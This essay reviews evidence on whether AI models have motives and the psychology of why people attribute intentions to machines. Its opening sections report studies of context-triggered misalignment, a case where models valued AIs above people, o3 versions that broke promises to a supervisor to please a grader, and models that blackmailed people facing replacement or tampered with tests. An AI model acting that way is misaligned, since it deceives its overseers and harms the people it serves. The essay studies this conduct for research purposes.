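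Later experiments cast doubt on the idea that training swaps one stable character for another. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A model trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code behaved well in ordinary tests, but gave misaligned answers 22% of the time when told to format its reply as code. A later model, GPT-4.1, also gave misaligned answers after training on the harmless-looking educational data if the question contained similar educational cues.

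These models also don't describe themselves consistently. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained copies of one model on six kinds of bad data and asked each copy whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The copies trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports or bad medical advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned description. Yet the copies trained on bad legal or security advice answered more than 90% of questions harmfully in at least one of ten attempts.

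*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites another difficulty for the idea that fine-tuning simply switches on an evil character. How far a question is from the training examples predicts whether a fine-tuned model will answer it harmfully, but a model told to act as an evil character shows a different pattern. If the idea were right, the two patterns should match.

A person's malice usually has a target and persists when the subject changes, whereas the hostility in these models can depend on whether someone mentions fish. This hostility is a real disposition, and dangerous in a deployed system, but it falls short of a lasting motive to hurt people. Still, assuming that a machine can't be spiteful because it is only a machine leads to bad predictions about its behaviour.

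### Whether a model's choices form a ranking

If language models preferred nothing, they might answer like the delivery robot that took whichever action came first on its list. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether 23 language models had preferences. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and repeated the question with the order reversed. A model that always took the first option would appear to choose each outcome in a pair half the time.

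The simplest sign that a model ranks its options is that its preferences don't form cycles. A model's preferences form a cycle if it prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all sets of three options would form cycles, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, the rate was below 1%.

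They also fitted a numerical value to each outcome. Since models sometimes change their answers, each value has an average, μ, and a variance, σ², which represents how much it fluctuates. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 79% of the time. If the averages are equal, it should choose x half the time, which is how indifference between two outcomes would appear. Larger models fitted this pattern better than smaller ones.

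*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the exercise with seven newer models and four subjects, including animals and government policy. On average, the fitted values predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back. Today's models are therefore not indifferent between outcomes, at least when asked to compare two descriptions.

It is less certain how much these rankings reveal about motives, because models' answers can depend on how a question is presented. *Style over Story* (2025) cites studies in which small changes in phrasing, or in the order of the options, substantially altered models' answers. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) addresses the same concern by comparing what models say they prefer with what they choose when researchers reword a problem, for example by changing how they describe the number of people a treatment would save. Mazeika and colleagues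 averaged answers over two orders of the options, which removes the effect of order but hides how often the answer depended on it.

A more serious problem is that these are answers to a questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues reported some alarming values, including cases where models valued AI systems above people. These values would matter a great deal if they guided action, but *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between the models' rankings and their behaviour. Similarly, a person who says they prefer opera to football, but never goes to the opera when offered a ticket, has given a consistent answer without showing much of a motive.

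### Siding with the grader

If reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, a model might learn to pursue the score itself. Ordinary tests can't easily detect this, because such a model behaves exactly like a helpful one as long as the grader rewards helpful behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell score-seeking models from helpful ones by changing what the model believed about its grader.

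Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents implied that the grader preferred one style of programming and the company's leadership preferred the opposite, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how an AI responded, so neither copy could simply imitate an AI it had read about. If each copy used the style that its own documents said the grader preferred, the model was following the grader.

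The two parties needed opposite preferences. When the researchers changed only one party's preference in early trials, the models sometimes inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model that adopts the grader's style because it thinks users will like it too is trying to be helpful.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whether the grader conflicted with the users, the leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed little when the conflict did not involve the grader, so the later versions had not become more obedient to authority in general.

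The clearest result came from a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finished tasks while the leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
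|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% shows that most of the late version's honesty depended on a belief about scoring. A supervisor who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model cared about keeping its word. In another case, which the researchers picked as a vivid illustration, a user asked for an odd number, but the model disregarded the request after noticing a line suggesting that the grader rewarded even ones.

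This comes closer to indifference to people than anything in the emergent misalignment experiments. The late version gave little weight to what the supervisor had been promised compared with the grader's expected verdict, just as the land optimiser gave little weight to the garden. It did not seem to want to hurt the supervisor. The resemblance is incomplete because the experiment measured the weight given to people's wishes rather than their welfare, and a promise about an editing tool has little to do with anyone's welfare.

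Training that rewards cheating strengthens this tendency. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, supplied a model that had learned to pass programming tests by tampering with them. On one choice of style, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the unmodified model and 86 in the cheating one. The rise was smaller in a second pair of models, from 2 points to 15.

The o3 results come from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the versions tested were not the product OpenAI released. Training on invented documents may also change a model in unintended ways. When Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership, it usually identified the right target. It could not distinguish a model that sought a high score for its own sake from one that sought it as a means to something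 else, such as avoiding further changes to its goals.

### Human motives, a role or something alien

Researchers who accept all these results still disagree about what explains them. On one view, language models inherit human-like motives from their training text, and later training selects among those motives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this view in January 2026. It fits the emotion vectors, which exist before assistant training, and the villains that researchers found while looking for the origins of emergent misalignment. It explains less well why grader-following grows during reinforcement learning, although people who are constantly tested also learn to please the examiner.

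The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 thinking of language models as playing roles. As Sofroniew and colleagues summarise it, a model in conversation is a simulator that maintains a range of possible characters. A novelist who has not decided whether a butler is the murderer can write early scenes that fit either version. On this view, asking what the model really wants may be like asking whether the butler is guilty before the novelist has decided. This idea helps explain Dubiński's results, in which a mention of the sea was enough to bring out a different character.

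Sofroniew and colleagues argue that a model's motives can do harm even if it is only playing a role, because the Assistant is the character that answers the questions and uses the tools. When the role includes desperation, the model blackmails people more often. If it had access to a company's email, it would really send the threat.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a third view, that training produces alien drives which mostly coincide with helpfulness while the system is weak. Their evidence, quoted in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), includes models that blackmail people, cheat on programming tasks and flatter users, and the chatbot Grok's praise of Hitler. Yudkowsky and Soares regard a model's friendly manner as very weak evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it "over and over and over" until it talked that way. Many different goals could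 lead a system to play a friendly role, and they expect most of those goals to have bad results once a powerful system pursues them to the limit.

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, reply that people do everything on the list, since Hitler was human and people flatter and cheat. They think the list is better evidence for "human drives" than for alien ones. They also object that no behaviour could count against the theory if bad behaviour confirms it and good behaviour is treated as pretence. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

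They are right about the list. Blackmail under threat of replacement and hostility copied from villains are familiar human behaviour, and the experiments on emotion and persona features link both to what models learned from human text. The cookie comparison is weaker because nobody rewarded the colleague thousands of times for seeming generous. A model's situation is closer to that of a job applicant who has practised for the interview. Højmark and colleagues also showed that the suspicion can be tested. They took one good behaviour with two possible explanations, changed the model's beliefs so that the two explanations predicted different behaviour, and found that the less flattering explanation was mostly right for the late version of o3.

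That result gives little support to alien drives either. Barnett and colleagues argue that training adjusts every connection in a network directly, whereas evolution could shape human brains only through genes, so what developers train for should predict what they get. A model that learns to seek high scores when developers reward them fits this argument, but it also illustrates Wiener's problem, since a predictable motive can still be the wrong one. One reader of their essay added that a human who became superintelligent could easily cause a disaster too, because that person's preferences would differ from other people's and would probably be selfish. Neither hatred nor an alien goal is needed to explain the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents were mainly trying to find out how the testers scored them.

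The strongest evidence about motives comes from interventions like these. Showing a preference takes a consistent set of answers rather than a single one. Steering shows that an internal state causes a behaviour, and changing a model's beliefs shows which result the behaviour was aimed at. None of the studies has combined these methods over long tasks, where a lasting motive would matter most.

### Why none of this settles whether models feel

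A representation of an emotion can affect behaviour without anybody feeling the emotion. The same "desperate" vector responded both to a frightened executive in an email and to Alex's own position, and few people would conclude that the model felt the executive's fear. Sofroniew and colleagues, like Smith, point out that human emotion also involves a body, and they add that it usually lasts from one moment to the next. These differences don't prove that a model feels nothing, because nobody has established that feeling requires a body or a lasting mood.

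What models say about themselves is weak evidence of whether they have feelings. Some of Weckauff's models called themselves aligned while giving harmful answers, so they misdescribed behaviour that anyone could check, and a feeling is much harder to check. Assistant training also changes what models say about themselves. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how it felt about the possibility of Anthropic no longer offering it. Before assistant training, the network replied that it had no strong sense of self-preservation and would accept the decision. Afterwards, it said that if it had something like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". A network trained on human writing could produce either answer whether or not it had feelings.

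## How people infer motives from movement, surprise and harm

People saw motives in objects long before machines could talk, and they need very little evidence to do it. In a famous early demonstration, viewers saw motives in two triangles and a disc moving around a box. Language models can also describe feelings fluently, which helps explain why some users believe them.

### A film of moving shapes

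For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film about two and a half minutes long by moving cardboard shapes a little at a time and photographing each step. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens and shuts like a door. At one point the large triangle moves quickly up to the small one and stops as they touch, and the small one moves away in the same direction. Later the large triangle follows the other two shapes twice around the rectangle. After they leave, the large triangle strikes the rectangle's walls until they break.

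Heider and Simmel showed the film to 34 women studying at Smith College and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living creatures, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a girl, who arrives with another man. The men fight, the girl escapes with the second man, and the first man breaks down his own walls in a rage. The remaining woman used geometrical terms almost throughout, but called the large triangle "he" towards the end.

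Another 36 women were told to treat the movements as the actions of people, and they agreed about what those people were like, which the instructions had not specified. All but one described the large triangle as "aggressive", "angry", a "bully" or something similar, and 33 thought that the disc went into the house out of fear or for safety. Half thought that the triangles were two men fighting over a woman.

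Viewers inferred these motives from context, since a shape entering a house moves the same way whether it is hiding, chasing somebody or looking for something. Most viewers thought the disc went in to hide, because the triangles were fighting outside. They thought the large triangle went in to catch the disc, because it kept moving towards the disc once inside. Heider and Simmel gave the example of two animals running through high grass, one behind the other. We see a dog behind a rabbit as chasing it, but a small rabbit behind a big one as following it.

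Another 44 women watched the film in reverse, again with instructions to see the shapes as people. All but two did, but their stories varied much more. One described a prisoner escaping from an executioner, and another a husband and wife arguing over a child. The original order of events had evidently led the earlier viewers to similar conclusions.

A motive makes the film easier to follow. Without one, the breaking of the walls has no connection with the chase before it. If the large triangle is angry that the others got away, their escape explains why it breaks the walls.

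The experiment is good evidence that people readily describe moving shapes in terms of motives, but it doesn't show that they believe the shapes have any. One woman wrote a comic melodrama about a villain, a hero and a "sweet circle". The viewers were partly right to describe motives, because the people moving the shapes had them even though the shapes didn't. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, which introduced 32 new films, reports that many later researchers kept using the original one, so much of the later evidence depends on a single example.

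### Familiarity, prediction and company

People see motives in some things but not others, and to varying degrees. In *On seeing human* (2007), Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors that make anthropomorphism more likely.

One factor is how much people know about being human. This knowledge is their handiest guide to something unfamiliar, especially if it looks or moves like a person. Young children rely on it heavily when they reason about animals, and less as they learn what animals are like. According to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, eyes or a voice can also bring people to mind, which may be part of why chatbots seem human. The other two factors are the desire to understand and predict the things around us and the desire for company.

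*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) tested whether wanting to predict a machine makes people more likely to see a mind in it. In a survey of 49 students, those whose computers went wrong more often were more likely to say that the machine appeared to have a mind of its own, with a correlation of 0.52 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But students who know little about computers might both have more trouble with them and find them more mysterious, which could also explain the correlation. The researchers therefore ran experiments in which they varied only how predictable a machine was, or how much people wanted to predict it.

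In one of these experiments, participants read descriptions of gadgets, including Clocky, a furry alarm clock. Some read that they could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed the snooze button. Others read that it would do one or the other and that they couldn't choose which. In another experiment, visitors to a Chicago museum typed ten yes-or-no questions to a robot called Asimo. Its answers were unrelated to the questions. It gave some visitors the same answer eight times out of ten, and gave others five yeses and five noes. In a third experiment, people watched videos of a robot doing chores, and some earned a dollar each time they correctly predicted what it would do next.

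Participants then rated how much each machine seemed to have qualities such as intentions, consciousness and emotions, with 1 meaning "not at all".

| Experiment | Scale | Average rating in the comparison condition | Average rating with unpredictability or a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadgets that users could or could not control | 1 to 7 | 1.69 | 2.02 |
| Asimo's answers | 1 to 5 | 1.26 (mostly no), 1.57 (mostly yes) | 1.87 |
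| Paying people to predict a robot | 1 to 7 | 1.65 | 2.20 |

The payment experiment is especially useful because both groups watched the same robot do the same things, so the difference must have come from the viewers. But all of these ratings are low. Surprise only made people a little less firm in denying that an alarm clock had a mind. The difference between the Asimo that said yes and no equally often and the one that mostly said yes was also small enough to be due to chance.

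Waytz and colleagues had 23 volunteers rate similar gadgets in a brain scanner to test whether people meant such ratings literally. The unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region where Damasio's patients had damage. This region is active when people think about one another's minds, so the researchers concluded that people may mean it as more than a metaphor when they say a gadget has a mind. The result is suggestive, but the region also helps process rewards and failed predictions, which could explain the activity instead.

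In a final experiment, 42 people wrote about a dog, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes. The researchers asked them to treat two of these as if they were human and to describe the other two objectively. Participants felt they understood the ones they had treated as human better and could predict them more easily, but the researchers did not check whether the predictions came true. Someone who decides that a printer is spiteful may feel they understand it and still be unable to clear a paper jam. Philosophers have long debated whether treating a thing as if it had beliefs and desires, a strategy Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, helps to predict it.

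The desire for company has less support than the theory's other desire, the desire to predict, at least for machines. An experiment in 2008 suggested that lonely people were more likely to see gadgets as human. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) repeated the work with 885 Americans in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, and found little or no connection between loneliness and seeing gadgets as human. However, people did attribute more human qualities to gadgets that seemed harder to control, which agrees with Waytz's results.

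### The cost of missing an agent

In his 1993 book on religion, *Faces in the Clouds*, the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie gave an evolutionary explanation for why people see agents where there are none. A walker who mistakes a boulder for a bear wastes a little time, but failing to notice a real bear may be fatal. The psychologist Justin Barrett developed the idea, suggesting that people have an easily triggered mental device for detecting agents.

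A simple calculation shows why it might pay to make many mistakes of the harmless kind. Suppose a walker hears a rustle, and let p be the probability that an agent such as a bear caused it. A false alarm costs 1 unit, missing an agent costs 100, and being right costs nothing. The average costs are then

cost of ignoring the rustle = 100 × p

cost of assuming an agent = 1 × (1 − p)

The walker loses less on average by assuming an agent when 100p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is greater than 1/101 (just under 1%). If the probability is 2%, for example, the walker loses an average of 2 units by ignoring the rustle and 0.98 units by assuming a bear. The walker should retreat, even though 49 out of 50 such retreats will be unnecessary.

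The answer depends on how bad each mistake is. If missing an agent were only three times as bad as a false alarm, the walker should assume an agent is there only when p is above 1/4. A person who fled at every sound would also have little time to find food, which would make each false alarm worse.

The calculation favors acting cautiously, which doesn't require a false belief. The walker can back away while thinking that the rustle was probably the wind. Natural selection might therefore have made people jumpy without making them see minds everywhere. Even if it did produce a tendency to see minds, that tendency needn't come from a separate mental mechanism for detecting them. People would make many of the same mistakes if they tried to predict things by relying on what they know best, which is other people.

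Barrett and Amanda Johnson looked for the tendency in a 2003 experiment with moving marbles. People who had no control over the marbles described them as agents more often than people who did. But as Waytz and colleagues point out, the experiment only counted these descriptions, and people without control may simply have had more to say. A general desire to predict and control things could also explain the result. A more direct test is whether people detect more agents when they are in danger, since missing one could then do the most harm. In a series of experiments published in 2019, David Maij, Hein van Schie and Michiel van Elk found little evidence that they do.

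A habit of explaining things by their purpose may also account for some of the evidence. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* reports that adults distracted by another task are more inclined to explain natural events as if they had a purpose, for example that the sun shines to nurture life. Young children and people with Alzheimer's disease do the same. These explanations seem to come easily when people can't work out a better one, and they don't depend on detecting a threat such as a bear.

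### Why harm looks deliberate

In an experiment published in 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave people in a park a story about the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. When Knobe asked whether the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, 82% said yes. Other people read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% of them said that the chairman had helped the environment intentionally.

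In both stories the chairman, like the land optimiser at w = 0, gives weight to one thing and none to the other. Yet people judge the side effect intentional when it is bad and usually not when it is good. This is one of the more secure findings in the field. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that repeated 28 psychology experiments in many countries, found the same pattern. However, Knobe's characters were people, so the result is only indirect evidence of how people would judge a machine.

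Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether people are mistaken when they call the chairman's harm to the environment intentional but not his help. One account is that people call the harm intentional because they want to blame him. Another is that they are responding to a real difference, because only the chairman who harms the environment ignores a good reason to stop. People can think he harmed it intentionally without thinking he wanted to. But an observer who hears that a system harmed someone "intentionally" could easily assume that harm was the aim, and so mistake indifference for malice.

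Carey Morewedge (2009) found a similar asymmetry in guesses about who caused an event. In one experiment, a partner proposed how to divide some money, and participants guessed whether the partner was a person or a computer. They guessed a person more often when the offer was unusually stingy than when it was unusually generous, even when a human partner would have had no money at stake. In other experiments, people playing a game of chance were more likely to suspect that somebody had influenced the result when they lost than when they won, although they knew both results were equally likely.

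Waytz and colleagues note that these experiments did not measure whether people attribute intentions to a non-human thing that harms them. The experiments involved computers, but a person who decides that a mean offer must have come from a human has, in effect, decided that a computer would not make such an offer.

Some people are quicker than others to see hostility. In a 1980 study by the psychologist Kenneth Dodge, boys learned that another boy had spoiled their puzzle. When it was unclear whether he had meant to, aggressive boys were more likely than others to respond as though he had. Evelyn Rosset (2008) asked adults to judge actions that could have been accidental or deliberate, and they chose "deliberate" more often when they had to answer quickly. Both findings concern people judging people, but they suggest that seeing hostility depends partly on the observer's habits and circumstances.

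### Minds in the victims of harm

Harm can also affect how people see the victim. In *The Harm-Made Mind* (2013), Adrian Ward, Andrew Olsen and Daniel Wegner had participants read about a nurse who either deliberately unplugged the food supply of a patient in a vegetative state or did her job properly. Those who read about the harm attributed more mind to the patient. Harm had the same effect with a corpse and with George, a "highly complex social robot" that a scientist stabbed with a scalpel.

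The researchers' explanation is that people think of a moral wrong as something one mind does to another, so when a wrong has happened, they attribute a mind to the victim. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, participants thought such victims more capable not only of feeling pain but also of planning and self-control, although these abilities have little to do with being stabbed. But participants attributed less mind to Sharon, a fully conscious woman, when her boss abused her than when he treated her normally.

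Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, repeated the robot experiment twice. People again thought a harmed robot had more capacity for pain, but the results for how much mind they attributed to it overall conflicted. Whether the robot could detect and simulate emotions made no clear difference. The finding about pain therefore looks fairly reliable for robots, and the rest is less certain.

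Harm may lead people to attribute more mind to a figure even without deliberate cruelty. Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, showed 253 people pictures of a human or robotic figure, some with a burn on its face. Somebody was pointing a stun gun at the figure or offering it a flower. People attributed more mind to the burnt figures, both human and robotic, but it made no difference whether they saw the gun or the flower. The result for the human figure differs from Sharon's case. *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* reports that kindness can have a similar effect. People may find it easier to imagine what a thing feels once somebody is doing something to it or for it.

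In *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020), Swiderska and Küster found that people attributed less mind to harmful robots than to benevolent ones. People can judge how much mind something has separately from whether it acted on purpose, so this finding need not contradict the idea that people infer motives from bad outcomes. They might think that a robot meant to hit somebody and also that it has a cruder mind than a robot that helps people up.

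### Capacity to act and capacity to feel

Ratings of "more" or "less" mind can hide the difference between agency, the capacity to act, and experience, the capacity to feel. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Wegner based this distinction on a 2007 survey. They asked more than 2,000 people online to compare pairs of characters across 18 mental capacities. One question was whether a five-year-old girl or a chimpanzee was more able to feel pain. The 13 characters also included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet.

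The researchers found that the capacities fell into two groups, experience and agency. Characters who scored highly on one capacity in a group tended to score highly on the others in it. According to Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception*, experience included pride and embarrassment, and agency included memory and morality. People rated adults high on both, babies high on experience but low on agency, and God the reverse. They gave Kismet some agency but hardly any experience, so they saw it as something that might act but would not feel.

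That was a single robot, long before most people had used a language model, but *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), a later survey of many AI systems, found much the same. People attributed more agency to all of the systems than to lifeless objects. Cicero, a program Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, scored highest, about level with a chicken. Scores for experience were much lower. The highest, for a robot dog called Jennie, was still far below an ant's, and many of the other systems scored about the same as a rock.

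Most people attribute indifference of feeling to machines but don't think machines are passive. The agency and experience scales don't measure indifference to people, so a tireless nurse and a tireless assassin could both be rated high in agency and low in experience.

In *Feeling robots and human zombies* (2012), Kurt Gray and Wegner examined why very humanlike robots can be unsettling. People were more uneasy about machines that seemed able to feel than about machines that seemed able to plan and act. They were also uneasy about a person without feelings. People apparently expect humans to feel and machines not to, and are disturbed when either expectation fails.

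## Why machines that talk seem to have intentions

Heider and Simmel's viewers had to work out the triangles' motives for themselves, but a machine that talks can state a motive. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, sorted ChatGPT's replies into 17 kinds of human-like behaviour. They sorted generously, even counting the phrase "I see" as a reference to having a body. But one kind was stating a purpose or motive, as in "Alright, I need to approach this with care", and someone who reads that has much less to infer than someone watching a triangle.

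Conversation also depends on assuming that the other speaker has a purpose. If a man asks a colleague whether she is coming to lunch and she says she has a report due at two, he takes this as a no, although she hasn't mentioned lunch. He can do this only because he assumes she is trying to answer him. People may learn to connect talk with purpose very early. Reinecke reports in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist* that babies who can't yet speak treat communication as a sign of an agent, and that communication often matters more to them than whether the thing looks like an agent.

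### ELIZA

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a program called ELIZA that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's sentence for a keyword, matched the sentence to a pattern and put part of it into a ready-made reply. One of Weizenbaum's examples was "It seems that you hate me", which fits the pattern

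(any words) + you + (any words) + me

The words between "you" and "me" went into the reply:

What makes you think I + (those words) + you

Given the input "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA printed "What makes you think I hate you". The program contained no information about hatred and would have handled a nonsense verb in place of "hate" the same way.

When ELIZA found no keyword, it could print a stock phrase or return to something the user had typed earlier. In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user once typed only "Bullies". ELIZA printed a question about whether this had anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there, which she had mentioned near the start. The program had stored her earlier phrase to use when it found no keyword, but the question looks like insight.

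Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that it is the patient who makes this assumption, so a program's questions can seem purposeful even if the program has no purpose.

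Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA, reported that some people were very hard to convince that it was not human. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He concluded that even short contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The secretary's request doesn't establish this, because people also want privacy when they write in a diary, without thinking that the diary is listening.

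### Social rules without belief

Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon proposed in 2000 that people apply social rules to computers automatically, without believing that computers are people. Nass and his colleagues had collected many examples. People rated a computer more highly if it was labelled their teammate, according to *Talking body*, and preferred computers that flattered them. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* adds that people liked a computer better when it praised other computers than when it praised itself.

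A 1994 experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes the procedure and repeats it. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".) A computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, gave them a test, and then praised its own teaching. Participants rated the session either on that computer or on an identical one in another room. People are likely to judge a friend's speech more kindly when the friend asks them about it than when someone else does. Similarly, the 1994 participants who used the computer that had taught them gave an average rating of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who used the other one. Each group had only ten people.

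Heyselaar tested 132 people, mostly young adults at a Dutch university, and the average score was 5.7 on both computers. The original researchers had argued that people's brains evolved when only living things behaved socially, so a few decades of experience should make no difference. Heyselaar thinks the effect depends on novelty and expects it to fade for chatbots and robots too.

This is good evidence against the claim that everyone always responds socially to any computer. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because the desktop computer never called itself "I" and the experiment tested only politeness. Heyselaar also notes that today's participants may assume that all computers are connected, so they might have been equally polite on both computers. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts, but does not show, that chatbots will produce the effect, since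 they are still new and give stronger social cues.

*One size fits all?* reports that people treated robots less considerately than humans, though they could still be applying a weaker form of social rules to robots.

### What people attribute to language models

Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming carried out the best-known survey of whether people see minds in language models. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) reports that 67% of respondents thought tools like ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness. Imprint's *Tool or conscious entity?* reports that the sample was 300 Americans who roughly matched the country's population by gender and age.

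The 67% includes everyone who allowed even a slight possibility of consciousness. This is compatible with the later survey, in which many AI systems scored about as low as a rock for the capacity to feel, because an average can be very low even when most people answer above zero. People who used ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to it, which surprised Colombatto. Using it may lead people to see more of a mind in it, or people who see a mind in it may enjoy using it more. The survey mainly asked about experience rather than intentions.

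In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a description alone could change people's views. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults, none of them computing specialists, to watch one of three short videos or no video. One video presented language models as machines that predict the next word, another as tools with many uses, and the third as companions. The companion video compared talking to a model to talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you", according to an earlier report of the experiment, *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*.

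Participants then rated how capable language models were of 40 things, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable").

| Kind of capacity | Average after the companion video | Average in the other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as self-awareness | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |

The companion video raised the ratings even for capacities it had not mentioned. The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings, perhaps because most people already thought of language models as machines or tools. Some of the increase may have come from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

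One of the 40 items people rated was "having intentions". Chen and colleagues grouped the items by how their ratings varied together, and intentions fell in the emotional group, with free will and beliefs, rather than in the cognitive group, with reasoning and remembering. Across all participants, the emotional items averaged 1.75 and the cognitive items 4.60. People can evidently credit a model with much reasoning and very little inner life, although a group average doesn't show how they rated intentions.

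### A chatbot with hidden goals

Most recent studies are about consciousness or minds in general. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, studied intentions more directly. They built a companion chatbot called Day, and 22 adults talked to it over several weeks, for an average of about three and a half hours each. The participants knew that Day was an AI designed to mimic human behaviour, but not that it had a strategy and a goal for each conversation.

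The researchers switched between two strategies. In one, Day kept asking for more depth, such as how an event had made someone feel. In the other, it changed the subject, sometimes saying that it was bored. Participants saw more intention in the persistent questions, and some felt pushed by them. They took the changes of subject as deliberate attempts to take over. One woman said that Day "has a mind of its own".

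At the end, the researchers showed each participant Day's goals, its stored memories and its profile of that person. Some participants felt more in control, while others were disenchanted by seeing how Day worked.

Participants who felt that Day was steering the conversation had noticed the effect of real instructions, much as viewers of the moving shapes noticed patterns that people had put there. But Day's strategy changed as soon as the researchers replaced it, so it was less settled than most human motives. The study was small, most participants were in their twenties, the strategy they encountered depended on the date, and nobody talked to a version without a strategy. The study is therefore better evidence of how people come to see intentions in a chatbot than of how many people do.

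### Which features of a conversation matter

Companies can change much of what makes a chatbot seem like somebody. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) compares two products built on the same language model. One is a named chatbot that calls itself "I" and responds warmly. The other only completes lines of computer code. Macrine expects people to see the first as an agent, but largely not the second.

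First-person speech is one of these design choices. A developer could have a system print "the model's answer is" instead of "I think". Macrine cites a 2024 experiment in which Michelle Cohn and colleagues tested the effects of first-person pronouns and a synthetic voice on 2,165 people. The voice made people rate the system as more human-like, while the effect of "I" on trust depended on the context. Neither feature is necessary for people to treat a machine like a person. The computer in the 1994 experiment called itself "this computer", and Colombatto was struck that people attributed consciousness to what was "simply text on a screen".

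A model's claims to have feelings also seem to matter. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) used conversations written by the model Claude 3 Opus to study which features of a reply make it seem conscious. *AI models as consciousness attributors* summarises a survey of this kind, in which expressing emotion and reflecting on its own thinking made more difference than how knowledgeable the model seemed. People differed so much that the same feature could make a model seem more conscious to one person and less so to another. Developers have some control over how conscious a model seems, since training affects whether it says it has feelings.

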